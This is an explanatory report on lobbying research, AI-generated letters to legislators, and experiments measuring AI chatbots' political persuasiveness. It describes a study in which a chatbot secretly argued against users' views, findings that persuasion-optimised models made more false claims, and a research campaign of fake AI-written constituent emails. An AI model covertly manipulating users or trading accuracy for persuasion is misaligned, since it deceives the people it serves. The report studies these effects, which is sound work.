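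This is better evidence than a correlation between lobbying and tariffs, but it is still indirect, because Serlin and You inferred who lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations. Tariffs also suit the theory unusually well, because the jobs they protect are in particular places. If the theory is right, the usual comparison between industries that lobby and those that don't will understate what lobbying achieves, because those that don't also get some of the benefit.

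### Money and the status quo

Studies of famous bills distort the picture of lobbying because they leave out efforts that fail without attracting notice. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by sampling the issues lobbyists were working on. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, giving active ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years.

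Policy did not change on almost seven in ten issues in the first two years, and on six in ten it still had not changed after four years. When policy did change, the change was more often large than modest. Groups defending existing policy therefore had a great advantage, even though those seeking change outnumbered them and were more active.

Having more money than the other side made surprisingly little difference. The table shows the share of issues on which the side with more of each resource got what it wanted. The ranges are calculated from those shares and the number of issues.

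| Resource | Issues | Better-resourced side won | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% | 40–64% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% | 35–59% |
| Members | 64 | 53% | 41–65% |
| Mid-level government allies | 55 | 56% | 43–69% |
| High-level government allies | 31 | 45% | 28–63% |

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side would win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Their data rule out 80%, but a 60% win rate remains possible for the side that spends more on lobbying, and would be valuable to an organisation that lobbies on dozens of issues. The bigger spender often loses, but the study doesn't show that spending is useless. In a broader analysis, they found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

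*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish–American War. Phone companies paid for the campaign and recruited consumer groups. Nearly 100 organisations supported it, and there was no organised opposition. In May 2000 the House passed the bill with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

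Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why money's influence is hard to see. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, as the phone companies and consumer groups did, and they win or lose together. A well-funded campaign that looks likely to succeed also prompts opponents to spend more. And existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so an industry that won its favourable rule 20 years ago needs only to prevent change. The study could not measure how money had shaped those older rules or kept some subjects from coming up.

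Mid-level allies inside government, such as committee chairs and senior agency officials, were more useful. Sides with more of these allies did better on three of the four measures of success, although the relationship was weak. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists should help the people best placed to move a bill. But committee chairs may also prefer to join causes that are already likely to win, which could produce the same pattern.

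### Access and connections

Kalla and Broockman's experiment gives the best causal evidence on access, because it randomly varied what each office was told about the people asking for a meeting. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked each of 191 House offices of one party to meet with about a dozen of its local members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the members it planned to bring had donated to political campaigns. Its emails called them "local campaign donors" to a third of the offices and "local constituents" to the rest.

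When the office knew that the people requesting a meeting were donors, the member or chief of staff met them 12.5% of the time (8 of 64 offices), compared with 2.4% otherwise (3 of 127). With so few of these meetings, Kalla and Broockman's evidence that donors had an advantage is stronger than their estimate of its size. Known donors were no more likely to get any meeting, but they met more senior people. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and it never came to a vote. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether meeting more senior people leads to a better legislative result.

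Lobbyists' fees give some idea of what clients think access is worth. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used US lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 to compare subject specialists with lobbyists who had political connections. Lobbyists counted as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. A contract that included a relevant specialist cost 3–5% more than a similar one without, while a relevant connection added 8–10%. In a comparison of individual lobbyists instead of contracts, specialists earned no clear premium, but lobbyists with several connections still did.

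Lobbyists also followed the politicians they knew to new issues. When a member moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to him became more likely to take on defence work. Expertise does not easily explain this, since knowledge of health policy is not much help in defence work. Bertrand and colleagues found this pattern only where the lobbyist and the politician belonged to the same party.

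According to Bertrand and colleagues, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost revenue when that senator left office. A senator's departure doesn't change what a former aide knows about tax law, so the loss suggests that clients had been paying for the connection. This is stronger evidence than comparing well-connected lobbyists with others, who may differ in talent. But it doesn't show exactly what the connection provided. Clients may have wanted their phone calls returned, or they may have valued what the aide knew about how that senator thought.

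Fees also measure what clients are willing to pay, which may be more than the lobbying is worth. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) still listed lobbying's effect on governments' policy choices among the main unresolved measurement problems.

### Witnesses and staff

Expert testimony is difficult to study for a similar reason. Committees invite their own witnesses, so when a chair agrees with a witness after a hearing, the chair may have picked her because they already agreed. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators regularly ask public interest groups to testify even when they have no money to give. This suggests legislators want something else from these groups, but that may only be support for a case they have already decided to make. Lester Milbrath concluded in his 1963 study of lobbying that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear" from witnesses.

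Researchers would need to know where members stood before a hearing, and how similar members who missed the testimony voted, to find out whether it changed anyone's position. The histories that Baumgartner and colleagues collected don't allow that comparison, but they show that testimony has limits. US farm groups testified repeatedly in favour of selling more food to Cuba, and their allies reintroduced the necessary bill in every Congress from 2001. It never came close to passing, because presidents of both parties did not want to offend Cuban-American voters in Florida.

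New evidence can matter more when it changes who supports each side. In another of the 98 cases, a report found that removing sulphur from petrol would reduce harmful emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Environmentalists and carmakers both supported the change, and oil refiners struggled to argue against it. The evidence persuaded the Environmental Protection Agency, which could act without assembling a legislative majority, to adopt the rule at the end of the Clinton administration. The Bush administration later extended it to diesel.

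Committees have a theoretical reason to invite witnesses who disagree. Bertrand and colleagues describe models in which a politician learns more from two lobbyists with opposite biases than from one, because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. They found some sign that politicians seek out lobbyists from the other side. Among the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a typical politician, 17% came from the other party, and among specialists the share was about nine percentage points higher. A committee that hears only from allies gets help with its argument but hears less about the argument's flaws.

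Evidence about legislative staff is often self-reported. Michael Neblo, a political scientist at Ohio State University, told Congress in December 2025 that congressional staff say personalised messages from constituents influence their work. He also said that the cheap digital channels most people use can make their messages seem less authentic to staff. Neblo drew partly on work by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how congressional offices operate.

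Staff can probably judge which messages look sincere, but it is harder for them to judge whether those messages change decisions. An aide who says that a letter had influence is guessing what the member would have done without it. She may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that constituents' letters make no difference, because the respectable answer is that they matter. A similar tendency affected Neblo's own survey, in which some 22% of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He estimates that the true figure is about one in seven, partly because people exaggerate their civic activity.

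Offices can also behave differently from how they would describe themselves in a survey. Abernathy found that their mail reports rarely separate support for a bill from opposition, and without that breakdown a member can't give much weight to the balance of opinion. Few offices would admit to reserving their most senior people for donors, but Kalla and Broockman found them doing something close to it. Staff are also not always sure where their own member stands, which one lobbyist told Leech and colleagues was why her group spoke to members directly.

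The partisan skew in constituents' mail extends beyond arguments about policy. In states with one senator from each party, Broockman and Ryan found the same skew even when people imagined needing help with a missing government benefit. Two offices that represent the same state can therefore hear from quite different people.

A vote is better evidence than an aide's opinion because it is the decision itself, and a researcher can check it. Researchers still need a comparison group, as in the trials of constituent contact, to tell whether advocacy changed the vote. Voting records also don't cover the work a legislator does before a vote, so neither votes nor staff surveys can give a full account of influence.

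### What AI makes cheaper

AI most clearly makes the drafting and research parts of lobbying cheaper. Lobbyists supplied lawmakers with both long before AI. In the 2009 House debate on health reform, more than a dozen members submitted official statements written wholly or partly by lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech, according to a newspaper report quoted by Bertrand and colleagues. With AI, a patients' group with two employees could offer similar help to allied lawmakers.

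A lobbyist's help is worth only the time it saves the office. If a draft would have taken an aide eight hours to write but takes five to check, the subsidy is three hours. House lawyers' complaints about AI-written bills suggest that checking a draft can even take longer than writing one from scratch. Offices also have their own chatbots, so an aide who can get a decent summary in a minute has less reason to be grateful for a lobbyist's.

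The more an aide trusts the source of a draft, the less checking it needs. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist's career, which gives an aide some reason to rely on the lobbyist's figures. A language model doesn't face that risk, so someone with a reputation to protect still has to read the draft and answer for it. Language models could be a problem for citizens' groups, whose main advantage in Washington has been credible research. When every trade association can produce a thorough-looking report within hours, a group's record of being right, which takes years to build, will matter more than the report.

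AI can supply only part of the political intelligence that lobbyists use. One group described by Leech and colleagues sorted all 435 House members into 223 firm opponents, 131 firm supporters and 81 in between, then gave the list to friendly party whips, the members who count and gather votes. AI can draft such a list from votes and public statements. But the group improved its list by talking to members and having their colleagues do the same, and people say things in those conversations that they would not put in writing.

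AI helps even less with access. It can write a flawless request for a meeting, but it can't make the sender a donor, a constituent or the senator's former aide. Expertise was easier to replace than connections even before language models arrived. Bertrand and colleagues found that when Congress became busy with an issue, specialists in it did not earn more, because other lobbyists moved in to do the work. They also found that lobbyists tied to a party earned more when that party was in power. If AI makes expertise even easier to supply, clients may pay relatively more for connections, though no known fee data show this yet.

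Opponents can use the same tools. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a serious challenge tends to mobilise the other side, and cheaper research makes it easier for both sides to respond. AI would also have done little for the phone-tax campaign, which had plenty of staff but ran out of time in the Senate. Small organisations probably have the most to gain if they already have a sympathetic member on the right committee but can't afford a researcher to help that member.

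## AI-written emails sent to state legislators

Writing to a lawmaker takes no donation, introduction or expertise, so constituent mail is probably the easiest form of advocacy to fake with AI. In 2020 Kreps and Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 language model could fake it well enough to get replies. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so their figures are best treated as historical. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model.

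### How the experiment worked

Kreps and Kriner chose six subjects: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Undergraduates wrote letters taking a left-wing or right-wing position on each. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes how the researchers trained GPT-3 on 12 letters, one from each side on each subject. They generated 100 letters for every combination of subject and side, or 1,200 in all.

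The researchers invented the senders, and for the AI letters they combined common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). They also phoned about 30 legislators' offices to ask how much email they received, so that they could space out the messages to avoid looking like spam. A program then sent an email every other day until 32,398 had gone to just over 7,100 legislators, four or five each. The researchers randomly assigned the political slant each legislator received.

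Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. If the emails were split evenly between the two and each counts as a separate observation, the 95% range for the gap is about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. At these rates, a batch of emails that would get nine replies if students wrote them would get about eight if GPT-3 did.

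The results varied by subject. On gun control and health, GPT-3's emails and the students' did about equally well. On education GPT-3's did slightly better, though chance could explain that. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes GPT-3's did worse. Kreps and Kriner put the gap at about four percentage points and stress how small it is. But if the students' emails on those subjects got replies at the average rate, GPT-3's got nearly a quarter fewer. With about 2,700 emails of each kind per subject, the experiment couldn't reliably detect gaps of less than two or three points, so it may have missed a small difference on gun control and health.

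### Spotting the fakes

After the experiment, Kreps and Kriner told the legislators what they had done, and several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. Some ignored any email that didn't identify the writer as a local constituent. Others represented so few people that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. A legislator from a less affluent district said constituents there "write like they talk", so the legislator had treated the more formal letters as spam or mail from outside the district.

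GPT-3 also made mistakes. In one email, the writer gave the name Rebecca Johnson and claimed to be a single father. Another, meant to oppose gun control, introduced its writer as a hunter and then strayed from its argument. Both emails were about guns, a subject on which GPT-3's emails got as many replies as the students' did, so either such mistakes were rare or few offices read closely enough for them to matter.

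Even people writing about the experiment could confuse GPT-3's letters with the students'. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman quotes the openings of two letters against gun control and credits a student with "I hope this letter finds you well", which GPT-3 wrote, according to Kreps and Kriner.

Gothamist's headline goes beyond what the experiment tested, however. The students were not the legislators' constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake constituent. A missing address or an unfamiliar name gives away an invented constituent whether a student or GPT-3 wrote the email. A real resident who mentioned her street and her children's school might have received many more replies than either group, but the experiment didn't measure this. It does show that GPT-3 could replace a student volunteer in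 a campaign of fake letters with few lost replies.

### What a reply measures

Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. Earlier researchers had used the same logic to look for discrimination by sending identical emails under names that suggested different ethnic groups. This method works reasonably well for comparing two kinds of email, but a reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the sender.

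The legislator who received Rebecca Johnson's email replied, agreeing with its position on guns, asking whether the writer's name was really Rebecca, and requesting a meeting. Another legislator replied warmly to "Margaret", a 15-year-old invented by GPT-3 who supported abortion rights because of a friend's experience. A reply rate counts these two answers equally, and would also count a stock letter from an aide who had read only the subject line.

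Replies also depend on things other than credibility. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2026), in *Disagreement driven disengagement?*, surveyed local policymakers and the public and found some evidence that policymakers are more willing to answer through channels they think their supporters use. A reply is also several steps from a vote, the outcome that Bergan's trials of constituent contact measured.

Language models write much better than they did in 2020 and make fewer obvious mistakes, and a campaign can easily give them local details. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a dishonest campaign could also take names from a voter database, so a legislator who checked whether the sender exists would not catch the deception. But in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, few offices had reason to suspect that a machine had written an email. Now they do, and some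 treat polished prose as a warning sign.

More recently, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examined a petition site that gave users a built-in AI writing tool. Raters scored 417 petitions without being asked to judge who had written them. Petitions from after the tool's arrival were better written and more persuasive on average, but, as the title indicates, their outcomes were no better. Petition signers are not legislators, but the result shows that a campaign can improve its writing without getting more of what it wants.

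### The objection to deceiving legislators

Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee of West Virginia's House of Delegates, was one of the legislators in the experiment. He objected that the researchers had faked constituents and then failed to answer his questions about it. In *There probably needs to be a law*, a column from September 2023, the radio host Erickson took up his complaint and called the legislators "victims". The column contains errors, including the claim that AI wrote all the letters, but its main point stands. Many state legislators have other jobs and share a few staff, and the reported response rates imply that they and their aides wrote about 5,300 replies to people who did not exist.

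Kreps and Kriner acknowledged the problem. Their university gave the design an extra ethics review, and they told legislators the truth afterwards. They also argued that the threat was urgent, given Russian interference in the 2016 election and the flood of fake net neutrality comments a year later.

Other researchers have defended studies that email politicians under false identities. In 2021 some British MPs complained that academics had wasted their time with emails from fictional constituents about the financial strain of lockdowns. Gaddis, Crabtree and nine co-authors replied in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* (2021) that people who know they are being studied hide their prejudices. Professional codes allow deception when the research is impossible without it and the harm is minimal. The paper also cited a survey in which politicians and citizens saw no problem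 with experiments on politicians.

Their defence fits requests for information better than advocacy letters. Gaddis and Crabtree themselves warn that a set of emails about a current policy issue could mislead an official about what constituents think, and Kreps and Kriner's emails were about such issues. Balancing left-wing and right-wing letters limited the distortion across the country, but an individual legislator could still have received mostly letters from one side. In Bergan's New Hampshire trial, about three emails per legislator seemed to be enough to change votes.

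Experiments on legislators do not always require deception. Researchers in Britain have recruited real constituents to write to their MPs with their own opinions. A new trial could ask such volunteers what they think about a bill, then randomly assign each to send a letter in her own words or a chatbot's version of it. This would deceive legislators much less, and it would test the use that honest campaigns care about, which is helping real constituents write.

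### What citizens think when they hear about AI mail

AI-written mail could also discourage people who don't use AI from writing to lawmakers, if they believe that lawmakers no longer trust email.

Schiff and Schiff's *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy* describes a June 2023 survey experiment with American adults, half of whom had never contacted an elected representative. One group saw an email to a state legislator about school funding and learned that ChatGPT had written it. A control group saw the same email without that information. The group that knew became more supportive of using AI to contact politicians. They were no more eager to write, though the researchers had expected them to be.

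Schiff and Schiff warned other respondents that mass AI-generated messages might lead politicians to doubt the authenticity of their mail. These respondents thought legislators would pay less attention to emails and that emails would have less influence on policy, but they still supported using AI for political messages. The researchers suggest that these respondents may have expected the technology to improve or seen no better alternative.

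This shows that a warning lowers people's expectations, but not that it stops them from writing. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, registered a plan for another survey experiment that should help. It will measure whether knowing about AI-written mail changes people's intention to contact politicians and their sense that politicians value hearing from them. At the end of April 2026, Daniel Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) listed no journal article with the results.

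### Why effort makes a letter informative

A letter is better evidence of how strongly its writer feels if it took more effort to write. If a letter takes an hour, a nurse who fears that a bill will close her ward will probably write it, while a neighbour with a vague opinion probably won't. If it takes ten seconds, both may send one, and the lawmaker can no longer tell which of them feels strongly.

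Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 20% chance that her district cares strongly about a bill. From experience, she thinks there is a 60% chance of getting at least 50 letters if the district does care and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Out of 100 such bills, the district would care about 20, and 12 of those would bring at least 50 letters. Four of the other 80 would too. So if she gets at least 50 letters, the chance that the district cares is 12 in 16, or 75%.

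Now suppose cheap AI raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6. Of 100 bills, 50 letters would arrive for 18 that the district cares about and 48 that it doesn't. The chance that the district cares about a bill with 50 letters is now 18 in 66, or 27%. The letters look as good as before, or better, but they should hardly change her estimate, which was 20% before any arrived.

All the damage comes from letters that arrive when the district doesn't care. The table adds two more cases, each also starting from a belief of 20%.

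| Situation | Chance of 50 letters if district cares | Chance if it doesn't | Belief if letters arrive | Belief if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes effort | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% | 10% |
| AI makes writing easy for everyone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| AI helps only people who care | 0.9 | 0.05 | 82% | 3% |
| AI floods the inbox and some concerned people give up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 20% |

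If AI helped only people who cared but struggled to write, such as those with poor English, letters would become more informative. Schiff and Schiff hope for this effect when they suggest that public-interest groups use AI to help citizens personalise their emails. The margin is narrow, though. If the probability that a concerned person writes is 0.9, letters become a weaker sign of concern than before once the probability that an unconcerned person writes exceeds 0.075. And if enough concerned people conclude that writing is futile, the mail can become useless as a guide to what the district cares about.

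The probabilities are invented, and a real lawmaker would not know them. She would notice that her inbox was fuller and have to guess why.

### How offices are responding

Kriner predicted that legislators would have to discount the volume of mail and rely more on town meetings and polls. The example supports his prediction, since a lawmaker who still took 50 letters to mean a 75% chance of strong feeling would be badly overconfident. Kreps was less worried. She thought the move from letters to email was bigger than the move from email templates to GPT-3, and that democracies had adapted to email.

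The growth in mail began long before AI. Terry Jermy, a British Labour MP, says that MPs received 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s and that most now get well over 200 emails a day. But offices coped with email partly by grouping messages with the same wording, and AI undermines that method.

About half the emails to one Labour MP's office involve AI in some form, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026), which cites The Guardian. The figure covers only that office, and nobody can reliably identify every email that a chatbot helped write.

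Kevin McCabe, a state representative, wrote in 2026 that he used to respect the effort behind a constituent's letter even when he disagreed with it, but that anyone can now use AI to produce a polished 2,500-word rebuttal in 30 seconds. He says he can recognise these rebuttals by their balanced paragraphs, numbered demands and confident citations of statutes that don't support the conclusion. He says he will keep answering serious questions, including from people who disagree with him, but won't treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as real engagement.

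McCabe's remarks about effort fit the example well, but his main complaint is about the time he spends answering, which the example leaves out. If a careful reply takes two hours, the legislator spends 240 times as long as the machine did. AI letters would cause this problem even if every one came from a constituent who cared deeply. McCabe adds that conscientious legislators suffer most, because they feel obliged to check each claim.

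He is also trying to pick out the letters that still show effort, rather than discounting all mail equally, as Kriner expected. This could preserve some of the information, but he can only know about the AI letters he has caught. A campaign can tell a chatbot to write plainly, hedge and misspell a word or two. He may also mistake a retired lawyer's letter for a chatbot's because she naturally writes in balanced paragraphs.

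### Who loses when letters count for less

Suppose the lawmaker in the example will spend time on a bill only if she thinks it more likely than not that her district cares. When writing took effort, a district that cared got her attention 60% of the time. Now that AI makes letters easy to write, receiving 50 of them raises her estimate of the chance that the district cares to only 27%, so a district that cares never gets her attention by mail. Fake campaigns gain nothing either, because she ignores all the letters. But nobody can stop writing without hurting their cause, since silence would now lower her estimate to 6%.

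The people who lose most are those who care a great deal and have no other way to show it. Kriner's alternatives, polls and town meetings, don't replace what they had. A poll is good at measuring how many people hold an opinion, but if 2% of a district have a child with a rare disease, a poll of 400 residents will include about eight of them. A town meeting gives them a chance to speak if they can attend on a weekday evening. Donors and companies with lobbyists lose much less because they can still meet with legislators.

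But letters have always favoured people with free time, good written English and confidence in dealing with officials, and AI takes away some of that advantage. Schiff and Schiff found that people who had already contacted the government, or trusted it more, were less supportive of using AI for political messages. They suggest that these people may want to protect their influence.

Some of the people who lose out when legislators' inboxes fill up have no interest in legislation. PoliticsHome reports that MPs' offices generally deal first with people who need specific and sometimes urgent help. But somebody has to find those emails among the rest. In November 2025 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah complained in the House of Commons that she had to manage an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam" and messages from Russian and Chinese bots, according to Westminster Brief's *Technology*. She said her constituents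 expected her to spend the time on their problems.

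## Experiments on AI persuasion of the public and what they imply for lawmakers

Kreps and Kriner counted legislators' replies, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Other researchers have measured persuasion directly by asking people their opinion before and after they read an AI's argument or debate with a chatbot. Their participants were members of the public, usually paid to take part. No published trial seems to have tested AI persuasion on politicians or officials, so the claim that AI can persuade a lawmaker is an inference from how ordinary people respond.

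### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

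The human persuaders were experienced and had good reasons to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

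| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |

AI therefore moved people by an average of about 13 points along the scale, which is different from 13% of people switching sides. Of the participants who started out opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

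Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims but were only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance. This is the closest thing to a test of using AI to train lobbyists.

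### Why AI did better

The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. This let it fit about 37 fact-checkable claims into a conversation, and the researchers think this claim density explains most of its advantage.

To test the idea, researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace. Its claim density fell to about 12, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a range of about 1.7 points either way. Participants also thought the slowed-down AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it. Their enjoyment ratings fell only about half as far. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

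Claim density can't fully explain the results, though. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies a total of fewer than five, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Either each of their claims was more convincing or something else about the debaters made up the difference. Slowing the AI down changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

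Results from other trials differ on how much facts matter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. It also worked better than instructing the model to tell stories or appeal to morals. They estimate that each additional claim added about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

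Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction with newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less so. Across 4,790 conversations, the prominence of sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people changed their views. Urging people to take a specific action was strongly associated with persuasion, although a chatbot may do this more often when someone is already being persuaded. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the prominence of evidence on a five-point scale instead of counting claims, so the two teams measured slightly different things. Claim density is a good explanation of why AI beat people in a fast text chat, but it may not apply to every model or every kind of message.

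Accuracy seems to matter less than quantity. In the 2025 trials, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A campaign that optimises only for persuasion therefore has little reason to remove errors, at least while its audience can't spot them.

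### Donations, and what was left after ten months

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude by 21p. However, the canvassers had to work by text, without their faces or voices. Giving away a few pence of unexpected money is also easier than setting up a monthly donation.

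In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, a median of ten months after their conversation, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

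Much of the persuasive effect fades early. In the 2025 trials with GPT-4o, about 40% of the initial effect remained after a month. A campaign that changes people's minds in January about a vote in November will probably have lost most of what it gained, so it would do better to wait until a few weeks before the vote. Talking to the same people repeatedly might also help, but nobody has shown that this would sustain the effect.

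### Getting people into the conversation

All these participants had agreed to hold a conversation for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of those other participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

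Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the estimated change in support would have been 1 percentage point from the covert persuasion, though that effect could have been zero, and 21 points from the open conversation.

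The covert chatbot had few openings to discuss basic income. It brought up the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it touches on jobs, money and AI, so they expected many openings. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added an economic news story and suggested questions when too few openings appeared.

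The secret instruction had a small effect only partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned the policy. The instruction raised the share of people who encountered the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, which is still a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A remark about basic income in a chat about rent is much weaker than a sustained argument. When the chatbot did mention the policy, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A more insistent chatbot might have persuaded more people, but users already rated the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

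An open campaign has to pay for people's attention instead. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost. They advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Recruiting people through Prolific, a paid survey website, cost $2.39 per conversation. Chen and colleagues assumed that every 100 conversations would produce five lasting changes of mind, so each persuaded voter would cost $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or $48. Their two trials on Meta implied costs of $53 and $74 per persuaded voter, and they estimated $100 for online video adverts.

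The comparison with adverts depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey is assumed to remain in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but used the lowest answer, 1%. At 14%, adverts would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter and looked far cheaper than chatbots, whose effect the researchers did not reduce at all. So the study doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper. It is better evidence that they are hard to scale, since talking to all of Prolific's 110,000 or so active American users would win only about 5,500 votes.

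Models have become more persuasive since then. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found no advantage for chatbots over campaign adverts, but the newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested later that year were more persuasive than adverts. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a video. But a conversation of seven exchanges takes much longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds. A better model makes each conversation more effective but doesn't make people more willing to start one, so the main limit is still how many people have these conversations.

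### Labels and warnings of bias

A campaign may not lose persuasive power by disclosing that an AI wrote its arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.1 points, give or take about 1.8 points.

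Older participants were an exception, moving about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human. This could matter for legislatures, whose members tend to be older than the public. But this was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

Warnings about a chatbot's political bias reduce persuasion more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28% (95% range 16% to 40%). Transcripts show that these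 participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

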